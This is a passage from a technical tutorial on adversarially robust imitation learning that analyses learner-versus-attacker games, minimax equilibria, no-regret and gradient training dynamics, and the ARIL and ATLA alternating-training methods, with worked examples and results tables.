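and the next state is $s'$ with probability $\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, P(s' \mid s, a)$. With finitely many states and actions, a best response therefore always exists, and the attacker never needs to randomise. With discounting and no time limit, one attack is also the worst from every starting state at once. The learner has no such luck, as the last examples below show.

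Gao and colleagues also claim that with the margin loss (the highest wrong score minus the right one), the network at the Stackelberg equilibrium has the highest accuracy under attack of any network with its structure. This doesn't follow in general. Maximizing the margin loss finds the right attack on each input, as in BETA, but the average margin loss doesn't measure how many inputs a network misclassifies. Suppose there are two inputs and two networks to choose from. Under attack, one network has margin losses of −10 and 1, and the other has −1 and −1. The leader minimizes the average loss, so it picks the first network, with an average of −4.5 against −1, even though only that network misclassifies an input.

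### When the order doesn't matter

Moving second never hurts. For any $\pi$ and $f$,

$$\min_{\pi'} J(\pi', f) \;\le\; J(\pi, f) \;\le\; \max_{f'} J(\pi, f'),$$

so the maximin, where the attacker commits first, is at most the minimax, where the learner does. If a Nash equilibrium exists, the two are equal. The learner's half of it then guarantees the value of the game, no other policy guarantees less, and so it also solves the Stackelberg problem.

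The learner's best mixture and a best response by the attacker do not always form a Nash equilibrium. In the earlier game of the two sensors, the learner's best mixture relies on the camera a quarter of the time and gives an error of 2.5 under either attack. Always attacking the camera is therefore a best response, but the learner could then cut the error to 2 by switching to the joint sensors. The learner's guarantee holds whichever best response the attacker picks, but a Nash equilibrium requires one that leaves the learner no better option.

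By Sion's minimax theorem, a saddle point exists and the order of play makes no difference if both strategy sets are convex and compact and the payoff is continuous, convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its members. Mixed strategies over finitely many options always satisfy these conditions, because the probabilities form a convex, compact set and the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. The same theorem applies when the opponent chooses an expert or a reward instead of an attack.

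Neural networks meet only some of the theorem's conditions. If each weight is kept within fixed bounds, the set of allowed weights is convex and compact, but the imitation error is not a convex function of the weights. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and one important case has an equilibrium without meeting them. Gao and colleagues' claim that Nash equilibria do not exist for networks of fixed structure is therefore too strong.

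### The case with value zero

Suppose that the expert is deterministic and robust, that realizability holds, and that the loss is never negative and is zero when the actions match. An exact copy of the expert then has zero error under every attack, because $\pi^e(f(s_h)) = \pi^e(s_h)$ at every step, and no policy can have a negative error. For any two attacks $f$ and $f'$ and any policy $\pi$, therefore,

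$$J(\pi^e, f') = 0 = J(\pi^e, f) \le J(\pi, f).$$

This is the definition of a saddle point, so the expert's policy forms a Nash equilibrium with any attacker, and the value of the game is zero. The proof doesn't require convexity or mixed strategies. It covers physical attacks as well as sensory ones because it uses only the learner's action in each state.

This equilibrium constrains the learner's strategy but not the attacker's. A behaviour-cloned policy can have zero error while the attacker does nothing and a large error once the attacker acts. Such a policy and an idle attacker are not in equilibrium, so zero error against the current attacker doesn't show that training has solved the game.

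The argument still holds approximately when no policy in $\Pi$ matches the expert exactly under every attack. If some policy in $\Pi$ stays within a loss of $\delta$ of the expert at every step under every attack, the minimax is at most $H\delta$. The maximin can't be below zero, so the order of moves changes the error by at most $H\delta$. Under sensory attacks, if the expert's actions change gradually, the earlier bound limits this change to $HK\varepsilon$.

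### Two corridors with swapped appearances

A robot starts in one of two corridors, each with probability one half. The expert turns left (L) in one and right (R) in the other. The episode lasts one step, and the loss is 1 for a wrong turn. The attacker controls the camera feed and can either leave the corridors' appearances alone or swap them. Swapping changes which way the expert would turn based on the picture, so the robust-expert assumption fails.

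| Learner's policy | Leave | Swap | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust appearances | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Invert appearances | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always L | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Always turning right gives the same errors as always turning left. If the learner commits first, its best choice is a constant turn, so the minimax is 1/2. If the attacker commits first to leaving or swapping, the learner plays the matching policy and makes no errors, so the pure maximin is 0. The pure maximin applies when an engineer can retrain after finding out which attack is in use, so it is a poor guide to the safety of a policy that is already deployed.

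If the attacker swaps with probability 1/2, the picture carries no information about the corridor, and every policy errs half the time. The attacker can therefore force an error of 1/2. The learner can hold the error to 1/2 by always turning left, so the mixed value is 1/2. Randomness helps only the attacker here, and only when it moves first, because as the follower it can do equally well without mixing.

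The result depends on which policies the learner has. Suppose $\Pi$ contains only trusting and inverting, with no safe constant policy. Both policies have a worst case of 1, so the pure minimax rises to 1, while the pure maximin stays at 0. If the learner picks between the two with a fair coin, its expected error is 1/2 under either attack, and the mixed value is still 1/2. Randomizing therefore lowers the learner's worst-case expected error from 1 to 1/2, as long as the attacker doesn't know the draw. An engineer who deploys a single network doesn't get this reduction.

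The equilibrium also depends on which attacks are allowed. If the attacker could also show the same picture in both corridors, then policies that trust the picture, invert it, or always turn the same way would all err half the time against that attack. The pure maximin would rise to 1/2, and with the constant turns available to the learner, the game would have a saddle point in pure strategies.

### Drawing a policy once per episode

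In a mixed strategy, the learner draws a whole policy before the episode and keeps it to the end. If it draws $\pi_i$ with probability $p_i$ and the attacker independently draws $f_j$ with probability $q_j$, the expected error is

$$J(p, q) = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, q_j\, J(\pi_i, f_j).$$

This is bilinear, meaning linear in $p$ for a fixed $q$ and linear in $q$ for a fixed $p$. Longer episodes and more complicated dynamics don't change that, because they affect only the numbers $J(\pi_i, f_j)$, which don't depend on $p$ or $q$.

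If a policy instead randomises at each state, the likelihood of a trajectory includes one of its action probabilities per step, so the error contains products of up to $H$ of them. For example, suppose a car passes two junctions that look alike, and the expert turns left at both. If the car wrongly turns right at the first, it reaches a different second junction, where the expert would turn right to get back. Always turning left gives an error of 0, and always turning right gives an error of 1, because only the first turn is wrong.

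If the car picks one of these two policies by a fair coin before setting out, its expected error is 1/2. If it tosses a new coin at each junction, it errs with probability one half at each, and the expected error is 1. More generally, a car that turns left with probability $x$ at each junction has the error

$$(1 - x) + x(1 - x) + (1 - x)x = 1 + x - 2x^2.$$

At $x = 1/2$ the error is greater than the average of its values at 0 and 1, so it is not convex in $x$. The minimax theorem for bilinear payoffs doesn't apply to such a policy.

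Mixing over whole plans can differ from randomising at each step when the player forgets what it has done. A car that remembered its first turn could repeat it at the second junction and reproduce the mixture exactly. Kuhn's theorem shows that, in general, a player who remembers everything it has seen and done can match any mixture over whole plans by randomising at each step. The theorem doesn't cover a network that maps only the current observation to an action, because the network doesn't remember earlier observations or actions.

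The policy the learner draws has to stay secret for the whole episode, because an attacker that watches the first few actions may work out which policy it is and adapt. One can model this by adding history-dependent attacks to $F$. The payoff remains bilinear, but the value of the game may rise.

### No-regret play reaches the minimax strategy

Repeated play turns the minimax theorem into an algorithm. In round $t$ the learner chooses a mixture $p_t$ over its policies with a no-regret algorithm such as Hedge. The attacker sees $p_t$ and answers with a best response $f_t$. After $T$ rounds, let $\bar p$ be the average of the learner's mixtures, and let $\bar q$ be the attacker's mixture that picks each of $f_1, \dots, f_T$ equally often. Write $R_T$ for the learner's regret and $v$ for the value of the game. Then

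$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_f J(\bar p, f) &= \max_f \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(p_t, f) \\
&\le \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_f J(p_t, f) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(p_t, f_t) \\
&= \min_\pi \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(\pi, f_t) + \frac{R_T}{T} \\
&= \min_\pi J(\pi, \bar q) + \frac{R_T}{T} \;\le\; v + \frac{R_T}{T}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line holds because the payoff is linear in the learner's mixture. The second holds because an attacker that can change its attack every round does at least as well as one that can't. The third is the definition of regret. The last line rewrites the average over rounds as the error against $\bar q$ and uses the fact that no attacker's mixture can force the learner's error above $v$.

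The average mixture is therefore within $R_T/T$ of the best possible guarantee. As the average regret goes to zero, the chain of inequalities also proves that the minimax of a finite game is no larger than its maximin, which is the harder direction of the minimax theorem.

With $N$ policies and an error per episode between 0 and $H$, Hedge tuned for $T$ rounds has an average regret of at most $H\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$. In the corridor game with only trusting and inverting, $N = 2$ and $H = 1$, so 139 rounds bring the worst case to 0.55 or less. With a thousand policies, the same precision takes 1,382 rounds. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, but Hedge still has to evaluate every policy in each round. For the millions of settings of a neural network, a training procedure has to replace that step.

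If the attacker's response falls short of the best response by at most $\beta$ in each round, the same steps give a guarantee of $v + R_T/T + \beta$. A weak attacker during training therefore makes the learner look safer than it is by up to $\beta$. The best response is also harder to find here than before, because the attacker doesn't know which policy the learner has drawn from the mixture, so its problem is no longer an ordinary Markov decision process.

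The guarantee applies to the average mixture, not the last policy. In the corridor game with two policies, the policy from any single round has a worst case of 1. To use the result, an engineer must store the policies from all rounds and draw one at random for each episode. Averaging the policies' action probabilities at each state does not preserve the guarantee, as the example of the car at the two junctions shows, and neither does averaging their weights.

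### No policy that is best from every state

So far the payoff has been a single number, the error averaged over starting states. In an ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, one policy is optimal from every state, so the best policy doesn't depend on where an episode begins. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* proves that under sensory attacks there may be no such policy among stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current observation. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* includes optimality from every state in its definition of a Stackelberg equilibrium, so an equilibrium of that kind may not exist even when the min-max problem has a solution.

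*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su et al., 2022) gives a small counterexample. In its version, two agents earn a reward in one state for choosing the same action and in the other for choosing different actions. The reward depends only on the state and whether the actions match, so replacing the agents with a single learner that has two actions gives the same numbers.

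The learner is in one of two rooms and can stay or move to the other. The expert moves out of room 1 and stays in room 2. Whichever room the learner is in, the attacker can make it look like room 1 or room 2. Each action that differs from the expert's adds 1 to the imitation error, discounted by $\gamma = 0.99$ per step, so the total over an endless episode is at most 100. Han and colleagues' reward is 1 exactly when the action matches this expert's, so subtracting their values from 100 gives the worst-case imitation errors.

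| Policy | Start in room 1 | Start in room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the expert | 100 | 100 |
| Always stay | 100 | 0 |
| Always move | 49.75 | 50.25 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50 | 50 |

The copy does worst because the attacker shows it the wrong room at every step. Always staying is the only policy with an error of 0 from room 2. Any other policy moves with some probability after seeing at least one of the pictures, and the attacker can show it that picture in room 2. But from room 1, always staying has twice the error of tossing a coin, so no policy is best from both rooms.

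The trade-off is in fact exact. The attacker can always show the same picture in both rooms, which reduces any stationary policy to one that moves with a fixed probability $z$. Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the errors of such a policy from the two rooms. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
W_1 &= (1 - z) + \gamma\big[z W_2 + (1 - z) W_1\big],\\
W_2 &= z + \gamma\big[z W_1 + (1 - z) W_2\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the two equations gives $W_1 + W_2 = 1 + \gamma(W_1 + W_2)$, so the errors always sum to 100. If the learner reduces its error in one room, its error in the other rises by the same amount.

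If the starting distribution is known, it determines which equilibrium the game has. Let $\mu$ be the probability that an episode starts in room 1. When $\mu$ is below one half, the best stationary policy is to always stay, with an average error of $100\mu$. When $\mu$ is above one half, it is to always move, with an error just under 50. Each of these policies also forms a saddle point with the attacker that shows the same picture everywhere. The best policy changes abruptly at $\mu = 1/2$, and a wrong guess about the start can greatly increase the error. For example, a learner that assumes $\mu = 0.1$ always stays, which gives an average error of 10 if the assumption is right but 100 if every episode starts in room 1.

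Han and colleagues prove that a policy with the best worst-case average exists when the starting distribution is known and there are finitely many states and actions. They show that the discounted return is continuous in both players' policies and then take a maximum over a compact set, much as in the proof for classifiers. This proves that a solution exists for a learner that moves first, which is a weaker result than the existence of a saddle point.

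A Nash equilibrium that holds from every state at once may not exist, as a variant of the two rooms shows. Let action A lead to room 1 from anywhere and action B lead to room 2, and let the expert choose A in room 1 and B in room 2. Always choosing A gives an error of 0 from room 1, and always choosing B gives 0 from room 2. An equilibrium for both starts would need one policy with zero error from each, but these requirements conflict. Even without such an equilibrium, the learner can lose very little in practice. If it starts in room 2 and always chooses A, it makes one error, then stays in room 1 and agrees with the expert forever.

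The problem doesn't arise in ordinary Markov games because both players see the true state, so one can solve each state separately and combine the solutions. Under a sensory attack, the learner may see the picture of room 1 while in room 2, so its response to that picture may have to work in both rooms. Zhou and Liu (2022) likewise report in *RoMFAC* that a Nash equilibrium need not exist when attackers choose the worst false observations for a group of agents.

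Memory can lower the learner's error, but it doesn't always remove it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* notes that partially observed problems typically need policies that depend on the history. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* uses the history to maintain a set of states that could be the true one. After each action, its method finds the states that are now reachable and removes those that no allowed attack could have made look like the new observation. In the original two rooms, a learner that knows it starts in room 1 can move once and then stay there, with an error of 0 instead of 49.75. If the start is uncertain, the lowest error a learner with memory can guarantee is 100 times the smaller of $\mu$ and $1 - \mu$. Two learners that take the same actions from different rooms always remain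 in different rooms, so their errors still sum to 100, and no policy is best from both starting rooms even with memory.

One can also give up on optimality and limit the damage an attack can do. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* bounds the loss of return by a constant times the largest change that an attack can make to the policy's action probabilities, which it measures in total variation (the largest change in the probability of any set of actions). The constant is

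$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1 this is 19,802, while the whole return is at most 100. The bound is therefore informative only if attacks change the action probabilities by less than about 0.005. It motivates training policies to respond smoothly, but rarely certifies one. A smooth policy can also be a bad one. The coin-tossing learner loses nothing to the attacker and still disagrees with the expert half the time.

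These results are less of a problem for the imitation game because the error $J$ already averages over the starting distribution $\rho$. The min-max formula therefore requires only the kind of optimum that Han and colleagues show to exist. Its solution can depend on $\rho$, however, which an engineer may know only roughly.

### Neural networks and gradient play

Knowing that an equilibrium exists is of limited use if training can't find it. Gradient methods compare a network only with slightly different ones, so the natural target is a local equilibrium. At a local Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by making a small change while the other's strategy stays fixed. This condition is too strict for a game in which the attacker moves second and will respond to any change the learner makes.

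Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan therefore proposed local minimax points. Let $x$ stand for the learner's weights and $y$ for the attacker's. At a local minimax point $(x^*, y^*)$ the attacker can't gain by a small change, and the learner can't gain by a small change once the attacker has made its best small reply. Formally, there must be a function $h(\delta)$ that shrinks to zero with $\delta$, such that for every small enough $\delta$ and all $x$ and $y$ within $\delta$ of $x^*$ and $y^*$,

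$$J(x^*, y) \;\le\; J(x^*, y^*) \;\le\; \max_{\|y' - y^*\| \le h(\delta)} J(x, y').$$

With the payoff $J(x, y) = -x^2 + 4xy - y^2$, measured relative to a constant level of error, $(0, 0)$ is a local minimax point but not a local Nash equilibrium. At this point the attacker has no better choice than $y = 0$. If the learner moves to $x = 0.1$ and the attacker stays at $y = 0$, the payoff falls to −0.01, so the point is not a local Nash equilibrium. But the attacker's best reply to $x$ is $y = 2x$, which raises the payoff to $3x^2$, or 0.03 at $x = 0.1$. The learner should therefore stay at zero, which makes $(0, 0)$ a local minimax point. A local minimax point guarantees nothing about distant attacks, and some games have none.

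Gradient play may fail to settle even on a payoff as simple as $J(x, y) = xy$, whose saddle point is $(0, 0)$. This is not an artificial case. In the corridor game with only trusting and inverting, let the learner trust with probability $1/2 + x$ and the attacker swap with probability $1/2 + y$. The expected error is then

$$\left(\tfrac12 + x\right)\left(\tfrac12 + y\right) + \left(\tfrac12 - x\right)\left(\tfrac12 - y\right) = \tfrac12 + 2xy,$$

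which is $xy$ apart from the constants. With the payoff $xy$, let both players take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, the learner downhill and the attacker uphill:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\, y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\, x_t.$$

Squaring and adding, the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 + \eta^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

Each step multiplies the distance from the saddle point by $\sqrt{1 + \eta^2}$, so the players spiral outwards. With $\eta = 0.1$, they complete a turn about every 63 steps, and the distance grows by a factor of 1.64 in 100 steps and 145 in 1,000. With a smaller step, they still spiral outwards, but more slowly. In the corridor game, the probabilities can't leave the range from 0 to 1, so the players end up circling near its limits. In each cycle, the learner trusts appearances, the attacker starts swapping, the learner inverts, and the attacker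 stops.

If the players take turns, so that the attacker responds to $x_{t+1}$ instead of $x_t$, the quantity $x^2 - \eta xy + y^2$ stays constant. For any $\eta$ below 2, this keeps them on an ellipse, so they no longer spiral outwards. They still don't converge, but their average positions do. Since $x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t$, the attacker's average position over $T$ steps is $(x_1 - x_{T+1})/(\eta T)$, which goes to zero because $x$ is bounded on the ellipse. The learner's average also goes to zero. This fits the no-regret result, in which the average strategy also did better than the last one.

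The cycling arises because the learner's best reply changes with the attack. When the game's value is zero, the expert's policy is a best reply to every attack, so cycling is less likely. It can still happen, because a network can reach zero error against the current attack with a policy that fails against the next one.

Han and colleagues tried this kind of simultaneous training on simulated groups of agents, giving each agent its own attacker network and training both kinds of network by gradient steps. In a task where three agents must spread out over three landmarks, their agents earned an average reward of −401 under trained attackers, compared with −516 for the best of three earlier methods. However, these attackers had been trained alongside Han and colleagues' own agents. The relevant test for a learner that moves first is against a new attacker trained on the finished policy, which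 could well find weaknesses that the old attackers missed.

An attacker that always plays its best response also removes the spiral on $xy$. If $y$ is limited to values between −1 and 1, the best response is $y = 1$ when $x$ is positive and $y = -1$ when $x$ is negative, so the learner's payoff becomes $|x|$. Gradient steps of size $\eta$ bring $x$ to within $\eta$ of zero and keep it there, and steps that shrink to zero slowly enough make $x$ converge to zero.

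## Training the attacker and the learner in alternation

An attacker that always plays its best response stops gradient play from spiralling. Wang and colleagues' ARIL (Adversarially Robust Imitation Learning) approximates such an attacker with a neural network. It trains the attacker against the current learner, retrains the learner on data collected under attack, and repeats. The expert answers queries throughout, so ARIL amounts to DAgger with an attacker present during data collection.

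### One round of ARIL

Round $i$ begins with a learner $\pi_i$:

1. Keep $\pi_i$ fixed and train an attacker $f_i$ by reinforcement learning to maximise $J(\pi_i, f)$, the imitation error over the whole episode.
2. Run $\pi_i$ and $f_i$ together, and record the true states $s_h$ and the corrupted observations $f_i(s_h)$.
3. Ask the expert for its action $\pi^e(s_h)$ in each true state.
4. Store each corrupted observation with the expert's action, alongside the data from earlier rounds.
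5. Train the next learner $\pi_{i+1}$ on all the data.

The learner gets its robustness from step 4. If the attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign, the new training example pairs the picture of the sign and sticker with the label "brake". Supervised learning on many such examples teaches the learner to ignore stickers. If the attacker does nothing, the stored observation is the true state, and the round is the same as in ordinary DAgger.

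These labels make sense only for a robust expert, because otherwise the same observation can receive contradictory labels. In the lane-keeping example, the attacker can show 0 when the car is at −0.1 and also when it is at 0.1, so the data contain the observation 0 with the labels 0.1 and −0.1. Training with squared loss fits the learner to their average, so it may steer too weakly even when nobody attacks. If the false offsets were as widely spread as the true positions and independent of them, the best linear fit would steer back only half as far as the expert does.

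Keeping the old data prevents the learner from forgetting how to handle an earlier attack, which the attacker could otherwise use again. It also does not reduce accuracy, because the stored labels remain correct. The right action in a state depends only on the expert, not on which learner and attacker reached that state.

### The attacker's decision process and its gradient

As shown earlier, choosing sensory attacks against a fixed learner is a Markov decision process. The survey by Schott and colleagues describes the learner's policy as part of the dynamics the attacker faces, because for the attacker, the learner's action and the world's response form a single transition.

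The same view works for physical attacks, but the order of events matters. In one version in the survey, the agent chooses its action and the attacker then changes the state before the action takes effect, as when a driver decides to change lanes just before the neighbouring cars move. Wang and colleagues' learner is better off because it sees the changed state before it acts.

Treating the attack as a decision process lets the attacker plan ahead, which FGSM can't do. Suppose an attacker can disturb a car once, with ten steps left in an episode. It can cause an error of 0.3 that sends the car onto a wide verge, where the learner agrees with the expert from then on, or an error of 0.2 that sends the car towards a ditch, where the learner is off by 0.5 at each of the nine remaining steps. An attacker that maximises the immediate loss chooses the verge, for a total loss of 0.3, while one that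 maximises the long-run loss chooses the ditch, for a total of 4.7.

To train a network $f_\phi$ with weights $\phi$ as the attacker, one needs the gradient of the imitation error with respect to $\phi$. Under a sensory attack, the likelihood of a trajectory contains $\phi$ only in the factors $\pi(a_h \mid f_\phi(s_h))$. The starting distribution and the transition probabilities drop out when one differentiates the logarithm, and so do the losses from before step $h$, since the action at step $h$ cannot affect them. What remains is

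$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla_\phi \log \pi\big(a_h \mid f_\phi(s_h)\big) \sum_{k=h}^{H} \ell\big(a_k, \pi^e(s_k)\big)\right].$$

By the chain rule, the first factor is

$$\nabla_\phi \log \pi\big(a_h \mid f_\phi(s_h)\big) = \left(\frac{\partial f_\phi(s_h)}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\hat s} \log \pi(a_h \mid \hat s)\Big|_{\hat s = f_\phi(s_h)}.$$

The gradient therefore passes through the learner's network before reaching the attacker's. The attacker uses it to learn changes to the observation that make actions followed by a large total loss more likely.

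For example, suppose the lane-keeping learner draws its action from a normal distribution with mean $-\hat s$ and standard deviation 0.1. The car is at 0, the attacker shows 0.05, and the learner draws −0.15. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the observation is $-(a + \hat s)/0.1^2 = 10$. If a large loss follows, the attacker raises the observation it shows in this state, which shifts the learner's mean further left and makes actions like −0.15 more common. In practice, the attacker first subtracts an average loss, so that only above-average losses have this effect.

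This formula requires the learner to act with some randomness while the attacker trains, because a deterministic learner has no log-probability to differentiate. Under a physical attack, it also requires the gradient of the transition probabilities $P(s_{h+1} \mid f_\phi(s_h), a_h)$, which depend on $\phi$, and this gradient is unknown without a differentiable simulator. Both requirements disappear if the attacker randomises. It then draws $\hat s_h$ from a distribution $\nu_\phi(\cdot \mid s_h)$, and the factor $\nabla_\phi \log \nu_\phi(\hat s_h \mid s_h)$ replaces the one above. This version needs no access to the learner's internals, but the attacker must learn by trial and error what it could have computed directly from the learner's gradient.

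An attacker without access to the weights can still do harm at deployment. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked several behaviour-cloning methods, including diffusion policies, and found most of them highly vulnerable. Attacks designed against one algorithm also worked against others. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports that an attacker can build a substitute for the target from recorded behaviour, even if the recordings come from a different system. Keeping a policy's weights secret is therefore a weak defence, which is a good reason to give the training attacker full access.

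### Learned attackers in reward-based learning

The reinforcement learning method most similar to ARIL is alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. Its attacker network outputs a change to the state, which the algorithm clips to the permitted range. The attacker treats the agent as a black box and receives the negative of the agent's reward.

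Before using this attacker for training, the paper tests it against policies that are already trained. The agents learned to make four simulated bodies run or hop forwards using PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. The table gives their average reward per episode. The third column of figures is for an attack that makes the largest possible immediate change to the action, and the fourth is for Robust Sarsa, an earlier attack that uses estimates of future reward.

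| Task | No attack | Random noise | Largest change in action | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

The two attacks that look ahead do far more damage than the one that considers only the current step. On Ant and HalfCheetah, Robust Sarsa nearly stops the agent, and the learned attacker makes it run backwards.

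Neural networks account for only part of an agent's vulnerability to attack, so smoothing a network can't remove all of it. The paper shows this in a small grid world, where the agent has no network and instead looks up the optimal action for each cell in a table. The attacker can report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. The agent walks straight to its goal when there is no attack, but the learned attack repeatedly leads it into a trap.

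Giving the policy memory did help, because past observations carry information about the true state. In the grid world, a policy with eight memory states almost eliminated the effect of the attack. For the larger tasks, the paper uses a recurrent network (an LSTM), which can carry information between steps. An imitation learner with a robust expert needs memory less, because a copy of the expert that looks only at the current observation already has zero error.

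ATLA alternates one PPO update for the agent with one for the attacker. The next table gives the agent's lowest average reward across six kinds of attack, which include hundreds of separately trained attackers. "Smoothing" penalises the policy for reacting to small changes in the observation.

| Task | PPO | Smoothing | ATLA | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
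| Hopper | 636 | 1,076 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 2,908 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Ant | −872 | 2,511 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | 3,028 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |

The paper claims that ATLA without memory outperforms smoothing on Hopper and Walker2d, but its figures show the reverse. Alternation alone beats ordinary PPO on every task but never beats smoothing. Combining alternation with smoothing works best on every task, which suggests that the two methods fix different weaknesses, with smoothing making the network less sensitive and the learned attacker exposing bad plans. The comparisons are fairly solid because each entry is the result for the agent with median robustness among 21 trained.

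Without an attack, the combination scored higher than smoothing on HalfCheetah (6,157 against 3,632) and Ant (5,359 against 4,292), but lower on Hopper (3,291 against 3,705) and Walker2d (3,842 against 4,487).

ARIL makes better use of its data than ATLA. A policy-gradient update needs runs of the current policy, so old runs become stale each time the policy improves. ARIL's stored labels stay correct, so the learner can use all of them. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, point out that alternation also doubles the number of runs, because the agent and the attacker each need their own. They propose removing the need for the attacker's runs by training one network to estimate the agent's future reward under attack. That network can also guide the attacker, because in a zero-sum game the attacker's expected future reward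 is the agent's with the sign reversed. The drawback is a weaker attacker, because a penalty keeps its choices close to a uniform draw from the permitted range.

This shortcut would save ARIL less work because its learner trains on labels and has no estimate of future error to share. ARIL would still have to train that estimate for the attacker.

### What the theorem guarantees

Wang and colleagues prove that at least one of the policies produced by ARIL has a small worst-case error. Suppose that ARIL runs for $T$ rounds. The proof uses the loss that the learner can actually compute from the data of round $i$,

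$$g_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_{1:H} \sim (\pi_i, f_i)}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \ell\big(\pi(f_i(s_h)), \pi^e(s_h)\big)\right].$$

Here $\pi_i$ and $f_i$ generate the states, and $\pi$ is any policy scored on those states. If $\pi$ randomises, the loss is an average over its actions. Scoring $\pi_i$ itself gives its true error, $g_i(\pi_i) = J(\pi_i, f_i)$.

Let $\varepsilon_{rl}$ be the most by which the attacker falls short of a best response in any round. Then for every $i$,

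$$\max_{f} J(\pi_i, f) \;\le\; J(\pi_i, f_i) + \varepsilon_{rl} = g_i(\pi_i) + \varepsilon_{rl}.$$

The smallest of $T$ numbers is at most their average, so

$$\min_i \max_f J(\pi_i, f) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} g_i(\pi_i) + \varepsilon_{rl}.$$

Next, let $\varepsilon_e$ bound the learner's average regret on the losses $g_1, \dots, g_T$. By the definition of regret,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} g_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \min_{\pi \in \Pi} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} g_i(\pi) + \varepsilon_e.$$

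With a robust expert and realizability, the minimum on the right is zero, because an exact copy of the expert gives the right action for every corrupted observation. The result is

$$\min_i \max_f J(\pi_i, f) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{rl} + \varepsilon_e.$$

Without realizability, the minimum stays in the bound as a third term,

$$\varepsilon_a = \min_{\pi \in \Pi} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} g_i(\pi),$$

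which is the lowest average loss that any single policy in $\Pi$ could have achieved on all the data ARIL collected.

More thorough reinforcement learning for the attacker reduces $\varepsilon_{rl}$, which also includes the error from any attacks in $F$ that the attacker's network cannot represent. More rounds, and more data in each, usually reduce $\varepsilon_e$. Only a richer policy class is sure to reduce $\varepsilon_a$.

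### Why the best policy and not the last

A low average error doesn't guarantee that the last policy has a low error. If four rounds give errors of 8, 5, 1 and 6, the average is 5, and the proof shows that at least one policy has an error of 5 or less against its attacker. Here the second and third policies meet that bound, but the last has an error of 6.

An engineer can find the best policy in the training records by taking the one with the lowest error against its own attacker. This is safe if $\varepsilon_{rl}$ is small in every round. But reinforcement learning sometimes fails to train a strong attacker, and the policy's measured error is then too low. For example, the third policy might have an error of 1 only because its attacker got stuck in training, when a better attacker would have caused an error of 9. Choosing the lowest error therefore favours rounds where the attacker was weak.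 A simple check is to train several new attackers against the chosen policy.

The bound on regret is also an assumption about the learner's training. ARIL fits the learner to all past data, a method called follow-the-leader in online learning because each round uses the strategy that would have done best so far. Its average regret goes to zero if the losses are strongly convex in the learner's choice, meaning they curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, but the loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights.

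With a robust expert and realizability, another argument works without convexity. Suppose that $\Pi$ contains $K$ policies, one of them an exact copy of the expert, and that the learner always picks a policy that fits all its data perfectly. If the current policy errs on the new data, it no longer fits all the data, so the learner never picks it again. The copy of the expert never errs, so this can happen to at most $K - 1$ policies. In at least one of the first $K$ rounds, therefore, the policy makes no error against its attacker, and its worst-case error is at most $\varepsilon_{rl}$. This also rules out the endless cycle between two policies. For a neural network, $K$ is too large to give a useful bound on the number of rounds, but the argument still shows why old data help.

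Without a robust expert, the cycle can return. Suppose the learner starts the game of the two corridors by trusting appearances. The attacker swaps them, so inverting now has the lowest loss on the data. The learner inverts and the attacker stops swapping. After these two rounds, trusting, inverting and always turning left all have the same total loss. If the learner breaks the tie by trusting appearances, the cycle starts again. The learner then makes an error in every round, and every policy it uses has a worst-case error of 1, compared with 1/2 for always turning left. Its average regret stays at 1/2, so $\varepsilon_e$ never shrinks.

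### Why the bound may miss the value of the game

When realizability fails, a small regret is not enough to reach the value of the game. The loss $g_i(\pi)$ evaluates $\pi$ on the distribution of states that $\pi_i$ and $f_i$ produced, although $\pi$ might have led the robot somewhere else. In the no-regret argument for mixed strategies, each policy's loss was its own error $J(\pi, f_t)$, so the best policy in hindsight could be compared with the value of the game, but the term $\varepsilon_a$ has no such connection to that value.

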